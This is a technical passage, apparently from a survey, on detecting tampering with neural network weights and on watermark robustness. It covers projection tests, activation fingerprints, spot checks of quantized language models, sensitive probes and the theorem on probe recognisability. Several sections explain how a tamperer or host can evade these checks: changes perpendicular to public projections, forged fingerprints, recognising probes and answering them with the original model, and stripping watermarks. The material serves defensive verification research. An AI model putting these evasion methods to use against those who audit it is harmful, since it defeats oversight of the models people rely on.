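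Now let a tamperer who doesn't know the lists make a change of length r. The radius follows in three steps:

1. Each sum moves by g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. For a fixed change, this is a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation r, however many weights the change involves.
2. The density of that variable is never higher than 1/(r√(2π)), so the chance that it lands between −T and T is at most √(2/π) × T/r.
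3. The k lists are independent, so the chance that all k sums stay within the threshold is at most (√(2/π) × T/r)^k.

Setting this equal to the miss rate β gives

radius = T × √(2/π) × β^(−1/k)

With T = 0.1 and a miss rate of one in a million, the radius falls quickly at first as the verifier adds projections:

| Secret projections | Guaranteed detection radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79,800 |
| 2 | 80 |
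| 5 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.16 |

This guarantee covers every direction. For any particular set of lists, some changes still leave every sum unchanged, because 20 numbers cannot determine 7 billion weights. But among changes as long as the radius, at most about one direction in a million keeps all the sums within the threshold, and a tamperer who doesn't know the lists can find one only by luck.

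The detection radius here does not depend on the number of weights, because this test assumes the verifier can read them almost exactly. With noisy readings, the separation radius grows with the fourth root of that number. Keeping the projections secret helps against a clever tamperer but does not reduce reading noise. If each of 10⁸ weights carried its own reading noise, a single projection would accumulate about 10,000 times the noise of one weight, and T would have to rise accordingly.

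The guarantee no longer holds if the tamperer knows the lists. Any change perpendicular to all k lists leaves every sum unchanged, however large the change is. The tamperer can make a planned change perpendicular while barely altering it, because this typically removes only a fraction k/d of its squared length. With 20 lists and 7 billion weights, that fraction is about three billionths.

The lists also stop being secret once the verifier hands them to a host that computes the sums. The verifier can therefore record sums for many sets of lists in advance and use each set once. Because a short random seed can generate each list, daily checks with 20 projections require storing only 7,300 sums a year plus the seeds. If a tamperer submits 1,000 altered models and each is checked with fresh lists, the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.1%.

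A host that has kept the original file can calculate correct sums from it while serving something else, just as it could hash the original file. So the verifier has to control the calculation or tie it to the work the host is actually doing.

### Activation fingerprints with a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. It projects a language model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, instead of its weights. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection matrix. For each chosen token, the provider multiplies the activations (at least 4,096 in modern models) by this matrix and sends the resulting k numbers. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, projects its own activations and measures the Euclidean distance between the two results.

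This works because random projections roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Reducing 4,096 activations to 32 numbers shortens a typical difference by a factor of about 11, and the shortened length varies by only about 12% between projections.

The team generated text from 2,000 prompts with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights. They set the alarm threshold using honest runs on different chips and software, then tested several altered configurations. The next table shows results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores are AUCs that count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, scaled so that guessing gives about 0.5.

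| Tokens compared | Weights stored in 4 bits | Attention cache stored in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The ordinary AUC, which includes thresholds with many false alarms, looks better but is misleading here. With a single token, it was 0.85 even when the provider had changed only the random seed for choosing tokens, which doesn't affect the activations for a given text. The honest runs came from a mixture of hardware while each altered run came from one machine, so the test was probably partly detecting differences in hardware.

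Fingerprints also have to be larger when the two sides use different types of chip. To reach a restricted AUC of 0.999 for the 8-bit cache, the provider had to send 0.28 bytes per token when the chips matched and 7.25 bytes when they differed. TOPLOC, an earlier method that sends the largest activations instead of random projections, needed 0.56 bytes when the chips matched and 32 bytes when they differed.

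These results don't give a detection radius, because Karvonen and colleagues did not measure how far 4-bit storage moved the weights, and the cache setting doesn't move them at all. Their projection is also not secret, since the provider has the seed. They argue instead that a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model would also have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints, and so would save nothing. This is convincing for a provider who wants to cut costs, but one who wants to bias the answers might gladly pay to run both models.

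Such a provider could generate text with the tampered model, feed it through the original and send perfect fingerprints. The team acknowledges that activation fingerprints can't show which model generated the text. Their companion method, Token-DiFR, checks this by fixing the random numbers used to choose each token. The verifier's copy picks the same token as an honest provider more than 98% of the time, and the test measures how far each mismatched token was from being chosen. Token-DiFR needs no fingerprints, but it took about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999, compared with two for activation fingerprints.

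### Spot checks

Another way to use randomness is to check a few parts of the model exactly. Suppose the model consists of N units, the tamperer has altered m of them, and the verifier picks k at random after the tamperer has committed to the file. Each pick avoids the altered units with probability at most 1 − m/N, so all k picks avoid them with probability at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is no more than e^(−km/N). A miss rate of β or lower therefore requires no more than

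k = (N/m) × ln(1/β)

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply this standard bound to quantized language models. A developer typically signs the full-precision weights, but many users download a compressed version that someone else has made. A verifier could repeat the compression for a random sample of *superblocks*, groups of 256 weights, and compare the results. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. With a miss rate of 5%, the verifier needs the following samples:

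| Superblocks altered | Superblocks to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 8,090 |
| 100 | 809,000 |
| 1 | 25.7 million (95% of all) |

The last row uses the exact probability because the formula would give a sample larger than the total number of superblocks. With 100 altered superblocks, the proofs that the sampled pieces belong to the committed file already take 0.2 to 0.65 gigabytes. The verifier would also need the matching full-precision weights, and if the developer has signed only one hash of the whole file, authenticating any part of it means downloading all 14 gigabytes. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend repeating the whole compression wherever possible.

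Small changes to a few superblocks can change a model's output. The same paper reports edits to the entry for a single token in Qwen2.5-1.5B's vocabulary matrix that moved each stored value by at most one step. In two of three trials, the edit changed the model's next token to a chosen one. In one of these, the model answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot. Because the entry spans only six superblocks (1,536 weights), a spot check would have to cover about 39% of the model to catch such an edit 95% of the time.

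Exact comparison also requires honest compression to produce the same file every time. With default settings, two types of processor produced different files for three of the four formats tested. One compiler setting removed the differences in that test. Without it, a spot check would raise false alarms.

The detection radius of a spot check is effectively a number of altered units, (N/k) × ln(1/β), rather than a Euclidean length. Spot checks complement the secret projections. A spot check will probably miss a large change to one weight, which a projection test easily detects. But it catches a tiny change to every weight at the first exact comparison, even if that change is below the projection threshold.

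The same formula applies to secret probes drawn at random from the inputs a model normally receives. If a backdoor affects one input in a million, a tester needs about three million probes for a 95% chance of hitting an affected input, however far the weights have moved.

### Public projections with random checks

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines the two ideas in a system for proving that a model was trained only on declared data. The trainer records every update in a tamper-evident log, including projections of each weight matrix before and after the update. These projections are public so that anyone can check a finished model against the log. A dishonest trainer can therefore look for weight changes that don't alter the projections.

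The projections are meant to force any changes they cannot register to be widespread. Each row of a weight matrix gets l random projections, and with probability one, any l columns of the projection matrix are linearly independent, so the projections register every change to at most l weights in the row. A change that leaves the projections exactly the same must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches, which makes a spot check more likely to find an altered weight.

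After the trainer commits to the result of an update, a hash of the commitments determines whether the system spot-checks that update by replaying it, which happens 1% of the time. During the replay, the system compares the projections, the complete internal state of the training algorithm and one randomly chosen weight. The trainer cannot cheat only on unchecked updates, because the system doesn't choose which updates to check until their results are fixed.

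The strength of this guarantee depends on what the trainer changes. Suppose each row has 4,096 weights and 41 projections. A hidden change must then alter at least 42 weights per row, or about 1% of them. If it affects every row but leaves the training state correct, the proven chance of catching it in one update is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. If it affects only one row of a model with 100 million weights, the chance is about one in 240 million. Undeclared training data will usually disturb the training state too, which any replay exposes. The chance of detection is then 1% per dishonest update, and the chance of catching at least one reaches 99% after 459 such updates.

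In experiments with a 1% replay rate, the system detected added, removed and substituted training data at almost exactly the predicted rates. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion weights.

The proof about projections assumes exact arithmetic, while real comparisons allow a small rounding error. A change to fewer than l + 1 weights moves the projections, but perhaps by less than that tolerance, so the proof doesn't give a Euclidean radius. Liu and Sharma tested this separately on a model with 100 million weights. Random changes to selected parts of the model either triggered the alarm or had almost no effect on the model's outputs, which is evidence about average sensitivity.

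They also tried a deliberate attack on an honestly trained model. They changed its behaviour on a few chosen texts while preserving it on others, and kept every step perpendicular to the public projections. All the resulting models they report still triggered the alarm. In exact arithmetic, perpendicular steps would not have moved the projections, so the alarms probably came from rounding errors that built up during the attack. An attacker who calculates the change with higher precision and corrects the projections at the end might avoid the alarm.

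## Sensitive test inputs and the risk that they are recognised

A customer who can only send inputs and read labels cannot check secret projections of the weights, but can choose which inputs to send. A weight change smaller than γ/(√2 × L) cannot alter an input's label, where γ is the input's margin and L is the sensitivity of its scores to the weights. The customer can lower this limit by finding inputs with a larger L or a smaller γ.

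In the earlier example, where (3, 4) entered the last layer, a margin of 0.5 gave a no-alarm radius of 0.071. For an input with a tenth of that margin, the radius is 0.0071. If the numbers entering the layer are also twice as large, it falls to 0.0035. A small no-alarm radius makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers alter real models and count how often the probes' labels change, or "flip".

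### Inputs with high sensitivity

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019; longer version *VerIDeep*) takes the first approach. Its method starts with an ordinary image and adjusts the pixels to maximise the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, while keeping the image close to the original. This sum is ‖J‖_F², where ‖J‖_F is the quantity that determined the average sensitivity in the previous section. Doubling ‖J‖_F therefore halves the length a random weight change typically needs to reach a given threshold.

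A single probe leaves blind spots. If a neuron outputs zero for that probe, small changes to the weights it feeds have no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate many candidates and build a set one probe at a time, always adding the candidate that activates the most neurons not yet covered. They tested these sets on a face recogniser, a traffic-sign classifier and a small image classifier, using only the top label:

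| Change to the model | Miss rate, 1 probe | 2 probes | 3 probes | 5 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger in the face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as anything else | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as one chosen sign | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% |

Choosing probes that cover different neurons seems to help. If the probes in the second row had missed independently of one another, two of them together would have missed 1.5% of the time instead of 0.04%. More detailed answers also helped. For the face recogniser, a single probe missed no cases when the service returned every probability to two decimal places.

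The method considers only the weights of the last layer because all the known attacks altered that layer. This reduces the computation, but an attacker could alter only earlier layers.

### Inputs with a small margin

*TamperNN*, also from 2019, mostly looks for inputs close to a decision boundary, where two labels have equal scores. One procedure, described earlier, shifts all the weights at random. Another nudges ordinary images towards a wrong label, using the smallest nudge that changes the labels of enough of them. A third generates images of random black and white pixels without using the model. Training does little to keep a model's labels stable on such images.

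On three networks that read handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label after quantization, compression, fine-tuning or watermarking. The nudged images were the most sensitive on average, with up to 86% changing label. Planting a hidden trigger in another digit-reading network changed the labels of about 45% of the random-pixel images, compared with 5% of ordinary ones.

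However, very small changes went undetected. Setting all weights below 0.004 to zero in a network of about 670,000 weights changed accuracy by 0.02% but flipped none of the 100 probes. Lowering the cut-off to 0.003 still changed weights but left accuracy on the 10,000 test images exactly the same.

*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024) looks for points where K labels meet instead of two. It adjusts an image, within a limit on the total change, to maximise

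−Σ yᵢ × ln yᵢ

where the sum runs over the K most likely labels and yᵢ is the probability of label i. For K of 3 or more, the maximum is reached when each of the K labels has probability 1/K. (For K = 2 it is reached at 0.37 each, with the remainder left to other labels.)

The paper's proof that a larger K increases sensitivity is weaker than it looks. It measures sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities, and assumes that tampering leaves each probability unchanged on average. Under that assumption the measure equals ln K however large the tampering is, and even if there was none. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. If K labels are tied and a weight change is equally likely to favour any of them, the recorded label stays the model's output with probability 1/K. The label for a single probe therefore changes half the time for K = 2 and 90% of the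 time for K = 10.

The experiments show the same trend, though with lower rates. They covered three image classifiers and six kinds of tampering, with ten altered models for each. The hardest cases included "targeted" attacks, which change the model's answer for one chosen input and little else. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one probe detected these attacks 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. With five probes and a large enough K, the method detected every kind of tampering in every trial.

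*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a small margin with high sensitivity by placing probes where the decision boundary is steep. Its objective increases the K highest scores while reducing their variance. These aims are compatible because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Large scores usually require large inputs to the last layer, which make the scores more sensitive to that layer's weights, as in the example with (3, 4).

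All these tests raise an alarm if any label differs from the recorded one, on the assumption that an untouched model always gives the same answer. He et al. therefore claim zero false alarms. That was true on their own hardware, but rounding differences on another chip could change the label of a probe very close to a decision boundary. This risk grows as the probe gets closer to the boundary.

### How many queries a test needs

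Suppose a particular alteration flips a randomly chosen probe with probability p. As with the spot checks, n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most β, the permitted miss rate, gives

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

With a 5% miss rate, p = 2% requires 149 queries and p = 41% requires six.

For weight changes in a given direction, the detection radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. A small change flips only inputs that were already close to a decision boundary, and the share of ordinary inputs that close is roughly proportional to the size of the change. If a change of length 1 flips 2% of ordinary inputs, a change of length 0.1 in the same direction flips about 0.2%, so detecting it takes about 1,500 queries instead of 149 by the same formula. Averaging n repeated noisy answers shrinks the radius only in proportion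 to 1/√n.

The formula requires the flip probability for the actual alteration, and an average over many alterations can be very misleading. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, measured flip rates for five methods on 270 altered image classifiers. Besides the three methods above, they included PublicCheck, which uses a generative model to move images across a boundary, and MiSentry, which looks for inputs on which the original disagrees with a collection of modified models. The classifiers covered three architectures and three image collections:

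| Alteration | Sensitive samples | Intersecting boundary | Steep boundary | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.01% | 15.47% | 21.36% | 2.46% | 0.50% | 0.24% |
| Targeted attack | 18.88% | 13.19% | 18.95% | 5.61% | 4.48% | 0.86% |
| Backdoor | 30.61% | 76.25% | 79.42% | 49.76% | 38.71% | 6.44% |
| Flipping up to five bits | 0.03% | 47.24% | 48.01% | 25.74% | 10.02% | 2.33% |
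| Quantization | 18.76% | 61.04% | 66.39% | 51.72% | 43.02% | 21.09% |
| Pruning | 9.68% | 61.39% | 62.04% | 40.84% | 28.06% | 11.61% |
| Average | 12.99% | 45.76% | 49.36% | 29.35% | 20.80% | 7.09% |

Based on its average, the sensitive-sample method would need 22 queries for a 5% miss rate. It would need about 30,000 to detect the last-layer fine-tuning, while a test using ordinary images would need about 1,250, which is odd because the sensitive-sample method targets the last layer. A likely explanation is that the fine-tuning moved the weights very little, and that inputs chosen only for a steep slope can still have wide margins.

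The rates are also much lower than those in the 2019 paper, where one sensitive sample detected between 51% and 98% of alterations. Hoque and colleagues tested different networks and alterations and limited how much each image could change, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Why sensitive probes stand out

A host that recognises the probes can keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer those queries, and serve the altered model to everyone else. Fingerprint designers have long known about this risk. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) required verification queries to be indistinguishable from normal ones, and reported detecting every alteration with fewer than ten queries. The probes of He and colleagues were also designed to be hard to spot. Both papers relied largely on the probes looking natural, but a host runs the model on every query and can learn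 much more about an input that way than a person would by looking at it.

Hoque and colleagues prove that some of this risk is unavoidable. They fix a probability distribution over alterations and define s(x) as the chance that an alteration drawn from it flips the label of input x. The *excess sensitivity* Δ is the average of s over the probes minus its average over ordinary inputs. Their theorem concerns the best possible recogniser, one that classifies each query as a probe or an ordinary input:

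balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + |Δ|)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of probes recognised and the share of ordinary inputs correctly passed over. Guessing gives 50%. The proof has two steps:

1. The total variation distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in average value that any function with values between 0 and 1 can have between them. Since s is one such function, the distance between probes and ordinary inputs is at least |Δ|.
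2. The best balanced accuracy for telling two distributions apart is (1 + their total variation distance)/2.

The first step works because probes and ordinary inputs would have the same average flip rate if they came from the same distribution. Keeping each probe secret doesn't help, because the theorem compares the two populations.

Hoque and colleagues estimated Δ for each method from the flip rates above. They also trained recognisers for a provider who knows which method the verifier uses:

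| Method | Excess sensitivity | Balanced accuracy guaranteed by the theorem | Balanced accuracy achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 95.6% |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.6% |
| Intersecting boundary | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% |
| Steep boundary | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100.0% |

Excess sensitivity explains only part of these results. The sensitive samples have the smallest gap, but the recogniser identified them almost perfectly. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the difference to traces that each method leaves when it generates its probes. A future method might avoid such traces, but if it kept the same excess sensitivity, the theorem's limit would still apply.

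### How recognition reverses the saving

If a provider answers recognised probes with the original model, only an unrecognised probe can reveal the tampering. Hoque and colleagues measured how often a probe both escaped recognition and changed its label. Putting their rates into the query-count formula, with a 5% miss rate, gives approximately:

| Method | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Queries before | Queries after |
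|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 12.99% | 0.0104% | 22 | 28,800 |
| MiSentry | 20.80% | 0.6059% | 13 | 490 |
| PublicCheck | 29.35% | 0.3844% | 9 | 780 |
| Intersecting boundary | 45.76% | 0.0163% | 5 | 18,400 |
| Steep boundary | 49.36% | at most 0.0022% | 5 | at least 136,000 |
| Ordinary images | 7.10% | 7.01% | 41 | 42 |

Every fingerprint method needed fewer queries than ordinary images before recognition, but at least ten times as many as ordinary images afterwards. The steep-boundary probes went from the most efficient to the least efficient, and none of those that escaped recognition flipped. Hoque and colleagues find the same reversal under a stricter criterion of ten flips with 95% probability. After recognition, ordinary images need 221 queries to meet it and the best fingerprint method needs 2,589.

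For the methods with any surviving flips, the flip rate fell further than the recognition rate alone would predict. The intersecting-boundary recogniser missed 0.11% of probes. If those probes had flipped at the original rate of 45.76%, the remaining flip rate would have been about 0.05%, three times the measured figure. The missed probes were evidently less sensitive than average.

The provider's recogniser was less reliable when it had not been trained on the method in use. It still caught at least 98% of the sensitive-sample, intersecting-boundary and steep-boundary probes, which appear to share recognisable features, but it caught only 66% of the MiSentry probes and 54% of the PublicCheck probes. In the least effective pairing, a recogniser trained on MiSentry caught a quarter of the PublicCheck probes. PublicCheck still kept its advantage over ordinary images there, needing 66 queries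 for ten flips. A verifier could benefit from an unpublished method, but only until the provider obtains examples of it.

### How far the argument reaches

The reversal requires the provider to keep the original model and control which model answers each query. Someone who flips bits in a server's memory or replaces a file usually has no such control. *TamperNN* also covers models on small devices, where there may be no room to store both the original and the altered model. In these cases, a few sensitive probes can still be enough to detect the change.

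A provider that compresses the model to save money has to keep the original available to answer recognised test inputs, but would rarely use it. In the experiments, the recognisers flagged an average of only 1.2% of ordinary images, so answering those with the original as well would add little cost.

Before this work, papers had mostly tested a less effective way to evade detection. The tamperer generates probes with the verifier's method and trains the altered model to keep their original labels. He and colleagues found that this made tampering easier to detect with their own probes, which differed from the tamperer's. For one poisoning attack, the miss rate with a single probe fell from 12.3% to 4.8%. In the intersecting-boundary experiments, training on 1,000 such probes eventually hid the tampering from those probes completely, but lowered the detection rate of fresh ones by only about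 ten percentage points. These results show that the alteration is hard to hide inside the weights, but they don't apply to a provider that answers with two different models.

The gap Δ depends on which alterations the verifier considers. For sensitive samples, the overall gap of 0.059 comes from only two of the six kinds, backdoors and targeted attacks, and the gap is slightly negative for the other four. The distance between probes and ordinary inputs doesn't depend on the alterations, so it must be at least as large as the largest gap. For steep-boundary probes, the backdoor gap alone is 0.730, which raises the guaranteed balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 86.5%.

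Probes can save many queries even if their flip rate is only slightly higher than that of ordinary images, because the saving depends on the ratio of the two rates and the theorem uses their difference. After the last-layer fine-tuning, PublicCheck's probes flipped 2.46% of the time, compared with 0.24% for ordinary images, which reduces the number of queries from about 1,250 to 121. The difference is only 0.022, so the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 51.1% in telling the probes from ordinary images. By itself, the theorem doesn't rule out probes that are both efficient and almost unrecognisable.

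A provider can remove any advantage that chosen probes have over ordinary inputs if it knows how common each kind of input is among probes and in ordinary traffic. It uses the original model to answer every kind that is more common among probes, and the altered model to answer the rest. Any input that reaches the altered model is then at least as common in ordinary traffic as among probes, so a random probe is no more likely than a random ordinary input to reach that model and get a changed answer, whatever the alteration. But if the probes closely resemble ordinary traffic, the provider may have to serve the original model to a large share of its users, which would defeat the purpose of the tampering.

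### Less conspicuous probes

MiSentry requires the model's uncertainty about a probe to fall within the range seen on ordinary inputs. In one of two attempts to make probes harder to recognise, Hoque and colleagues narrowed this range to cover only the middle fifth of ordinary inputs instead of all of them. On a 50-layer classifier, the share of probes recognised fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the flip rate also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%.

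The narrower range may still be worthwhile against a provider that filters queries. If recognition and flipping were independent, the share of probes that both escape recognition and flip would rise from 1.3% to 4.9%, making the probes several times more useful. The true shares are probably lower, since the more sensitive probes tend to be recognised first. Even with the narrower range, the probes are probably less useful than ordinary images against such a provider.

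Their second attempt, MAZE, also requires the model's internal response to a probe to resemble its response to ordinary inputs, and excludes inputs with very small margins. The recogniser trained for MAZE caught 60.5% of its probes, but 26.2% of the probes were images that MAZE had failed to alter and submitted unchanged. The recogniser caught 76.4% of the altered images.

The altered images flipped 7.19% of the time, almost the same as the 7.10% for ordinary images. Without filtering, MAZE therefore needed 216 queries for ten flips, compared with 221 for ordinary images. With filtering, and again assuming independence, only about 1.7% of the altered probes would both escape the filter and flip. Reaching a 5% miss rate would then take about 175 queries, compared with 42 for ordinary images. A verifier who expects the provider to filter queries would do better to send ordinary images, which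 also saves the effort of generating probes.

Language models present a similar choice. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends sensitive fingerprints to them, and the border inputs described earlier are also unusually sensitive prompts. Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it remains an open question how easily a provider could recognise these prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that providers might detect benchmark queries, or mix answers from two models to hide a substitution.

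In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use prompts like those of ordinary users and send each only once. For every prompt, they generate many responses with a trusted copy of the model and rank the service's response among them by how predictable its words are. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

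*API-TAIL* adapted this rank test to accept a range of honest configurations. With 200 requests, the adapted test failed to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with the panel's main substitute model. API-TAIL's own test, which also uses ordinary prompts, detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each honest service. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, so ordinary prompts can be affordable even when they require many more queries. Even with ordinary prompts, a provider could recognise an auditor by the account or the timing of the requests.

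## Watermark strength and the weight change needed to erase it

The size of the weight change needed to erase a robust watermark depends heavily on what the attacker knows. If a secret random mark is spread over 32,000 weights, an attacker who knows the mark needs a change no longer than the mark itself, while one who knows nothing about it needs a change about 45 times as long as the mark.

### A secret mark in the weights

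Suppose the owner draws one random number for each of d weights, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The owner keeps this list Δ secret and adds it to the weights, which moves them by about ε√d. To check a suspect model later, the owner subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and calculates

score = (Δ · D) / (ε × ‖D‖)

where D is the difference and Δ · D is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a model that has nothing to do with the mark, the score follows the standard normal distribution, whatever D is. A threshold of z = 4 therefore accuses an innocent model only 0.003% of the time. An intact marked model has D = Δ and scores about √d, which is 179 for 32,000 weights.

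Now an attacker who doesn't know Δ adds a further change, m times as long as the mark. The expected score follows in three steps:

1. The attacker's change is as likely to agree with Δ as to oppose it, so on average Δ · D stays at ε²d.
2. In many dimensions, two independent vectors are nearly perpendicular. The length of D therefore grows to about ε√d × √(1 + m²).
3. Dividing gives an expected score of √d / √(1 + m²).

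The expected score falls to the threshold z when

m = √(d/z² − 1)

For d = 32,000 and z = 4, the factor is 44.7. At that size the owner still finds the mark half the time, because the score varies by about 1 around its mean. The owner finds it 95% of the time if m is 32, and the attacker escapes 95% of the time if m is 76. The factor grows with the square root of the number of weights, so for a million weights it is 250. It doesn't depend on ε, because doubling ε doubles both the length of the change an attacker needs and how far the owner has to move the model.

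An attacker who knows Δ, or who has a copy of the unmarked model, can subtract the mark, which makes m equal to 1. Subtracting part of it may not lower the score, because the score depends on the direction of D and not on its length. If nothing else has changed, removing 99% of the mark leaves the score at 179.

Several customers might also pool their copies. If each copy carries an independent mark, averaging k copies reduces each mark's score to √(d/k). With d = 32,000 weights, reducing the score to 4 takes 2,000 copies.

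### A theorem about removal, and its assumptions

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put a mark of this kind into a language model's output biases. The last layer adds one bias to the score of each token in the vocabulary. With n biases, embedding the mark takes a change of length about ε√n. They prove that removing it takes a change of order εn/√(log n), which is longer by a factor of √(n/log n). For 32,000 biases this factor is roughly 50, close to the 45 above, although the theorem gives only growth rates and doesn't fix the constant. The logarithm appears because the attacker's chance of success has to approach zero as n grows, whereas the calculation above used a fixed threshold.

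The theorem assumes that, after seeing the marked biases, the attacker's belief about the original ones is a normal distribution centred on the marked values, so that every direction back to the original looks equally likely. This assumption fails if the attacker has an earlier, unmarked release. It can also fail because of the architecture. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) counts this scheme among those that require architectural changes. If models of a given type normally have no output biases, the attacker knows that the original values were all zero and can remove the mark by deleting the biases.

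The theorem also measures the damage to a model by the Euclidean length of the change, but a large change can leave the model's outputs the same. Adding the same number to every bias has no effect on the token probabilities, however large the number is. But to avoid false accusations, the detector that reads the weights in the accompanying proof rejects any model further than about εn/2 from the marked one. With 32,000 biases, adding 90ε to each would exceed this limit, so the detector would report no mark even though the outputs were unchanged. The owner could prevent this by subtracting the average bias from each bias before running the detector.

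A second detector needs only text, and adds up the secret numbers of the distinct tokens in a response. The mark makes tokens with positive numbers more likely, so if many tokens are plausible at each step, the average secret number of a chosen token rises from zero to about ε². Over k distinct tokens, the sum is about ε²k and its standard deviation is ε√k. The score is the sum divided by the standard deviation, or about ε√k, which is 5 for ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens. Real text scores lower because the mark hardly affects a token that the model was already almost certain to choose.

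In experiments with responses of about 300 tokens, Christ and colleagues detected at least 80% of marked responses from a model with 1.3 billion weights when ε was 0.5 or more. They then attacked a larger model by adding fresh random noise to its biases:

- Noise as strong as the mark left detection above 80% for ε of at least 0.6.
- Noise twice as strong reduced a quality score, which another language model awarded, from about 60 out of 100 to zero at ε = 1. The detector still found at least half of the responses.
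- Noise five times as strong brought quality close to zero for ε of at least 0.6. Most responses became so repetitive that they had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, which is too few for the test.

The text became useless long before the noise reached 45 times the mark, which supports the theorem for attackers who add noise blindly. This result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, which changes weights in directions that preserve the quality of the text.

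### GaussMark

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, also add a secret normal vector, but they add it to a matrix inside the network and look for it in text. Their key ξ has standard deviation σ in every entry. To test a text, the owner calculates the gradient g of the text's log-probability under the original model. This is the direction in which the marked weights would have to move to make the text more likely. The score is

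(ξ · g) / (σ × ‖g‖)

The marked model's weights have moved in the direction ξ, so the gradients of the texts it writes tend to align with ξ. A text with no connection to the key, whether written by a person or by any other model, has no such tendency, and its score is exactly standard normal over random keys. Once the owner has fixed a key, however, similar texts get similar scores because their gradients are similar, so an unlucky key could flag a whole group of similar innocent texts.

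The test needs one forward and one backward pass through the original model. Generating marked text takes no longer than generating ordinary text, since only the weights differ.

### Why detectability costs distortion

The score is closely tied to how far the marked model's text departs from the original's. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy. Here it is the average, over marked texts, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is under the marked model than under the original. For a small mark, the relationship follows in four steps:

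1. The marked model produces a text with approximately 1 + ξ · g times its original probability.
2. Over texts from the original model, ξ · g has mean zero and some variance v. The KL divergence is then about v/2.
3. Over texts from the marked model, the extra factor of 1 + ξ · g raises the mean of ξ · g from zero to v.
4. The score divides this by σ‖g‖, which is typically close to √v.

The average score is therefore

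z ≈ v/√v = √v = √(2 × KL divergence)

The average divergence over keys, K, is at least z²/2, where z is the average score of marked text. This holds even for a large mark, however it is embedded and however the weights are chosen. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives λz ≤ K + ln E[exp(λ × score)] for any number λ, where E is the average over unmarked text and random keys. The score is then standard normal, so the last term is λ²/2. Setting λ = z gives K ≥ z²/2.

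A false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5% require a z of about 4, so the divergence over the whole text must be at least 8. Because divergence adds up along the text, that is an average of 0.04 per token over 200 tokens, but only 0.01 over 800. This is the 1/√n law again, with tokens as the samples.

Both papers contain results useful for checking the formula. Zhao and colleagues prove that GaussMark's average divergence is at most a constant times σ²d, where d is the number of marked weights. They also work out a simplified case in which the "text" is a vector of d normally distributed numbers centred on the weights. The divergence in that case is about σ²d/2, so the formula predicts a score of σ√d. The exact calculation gives about σ√d/√(1 + σ²), which is nearly the same for small σ. Block and colleagues give a lower bound for the same case with σ² in place of σ, which is weaker when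 σ is below 1. Because of the extra factor √(1 + σ²), the score levels off once σ is large while the divergence keeps growing, so strengthening the mark eventually stops helping. In real models the score can even fall, and Block and colleagues found that the test lost power when σ became too large.

Watermarks that directly favour certain tokens follow the same relationship. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) works out how to maximise the share of "green" tokens, which a secret key selects, while keeping the divergence at each position below a limit. The best solution multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor that depends on how much the token helps the detector. In the simplest case, with a small limit of κ per token, this raises the number of green tokens in a text of N tokens by about √(2κN) standard deviations.

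### What MarkTune improves

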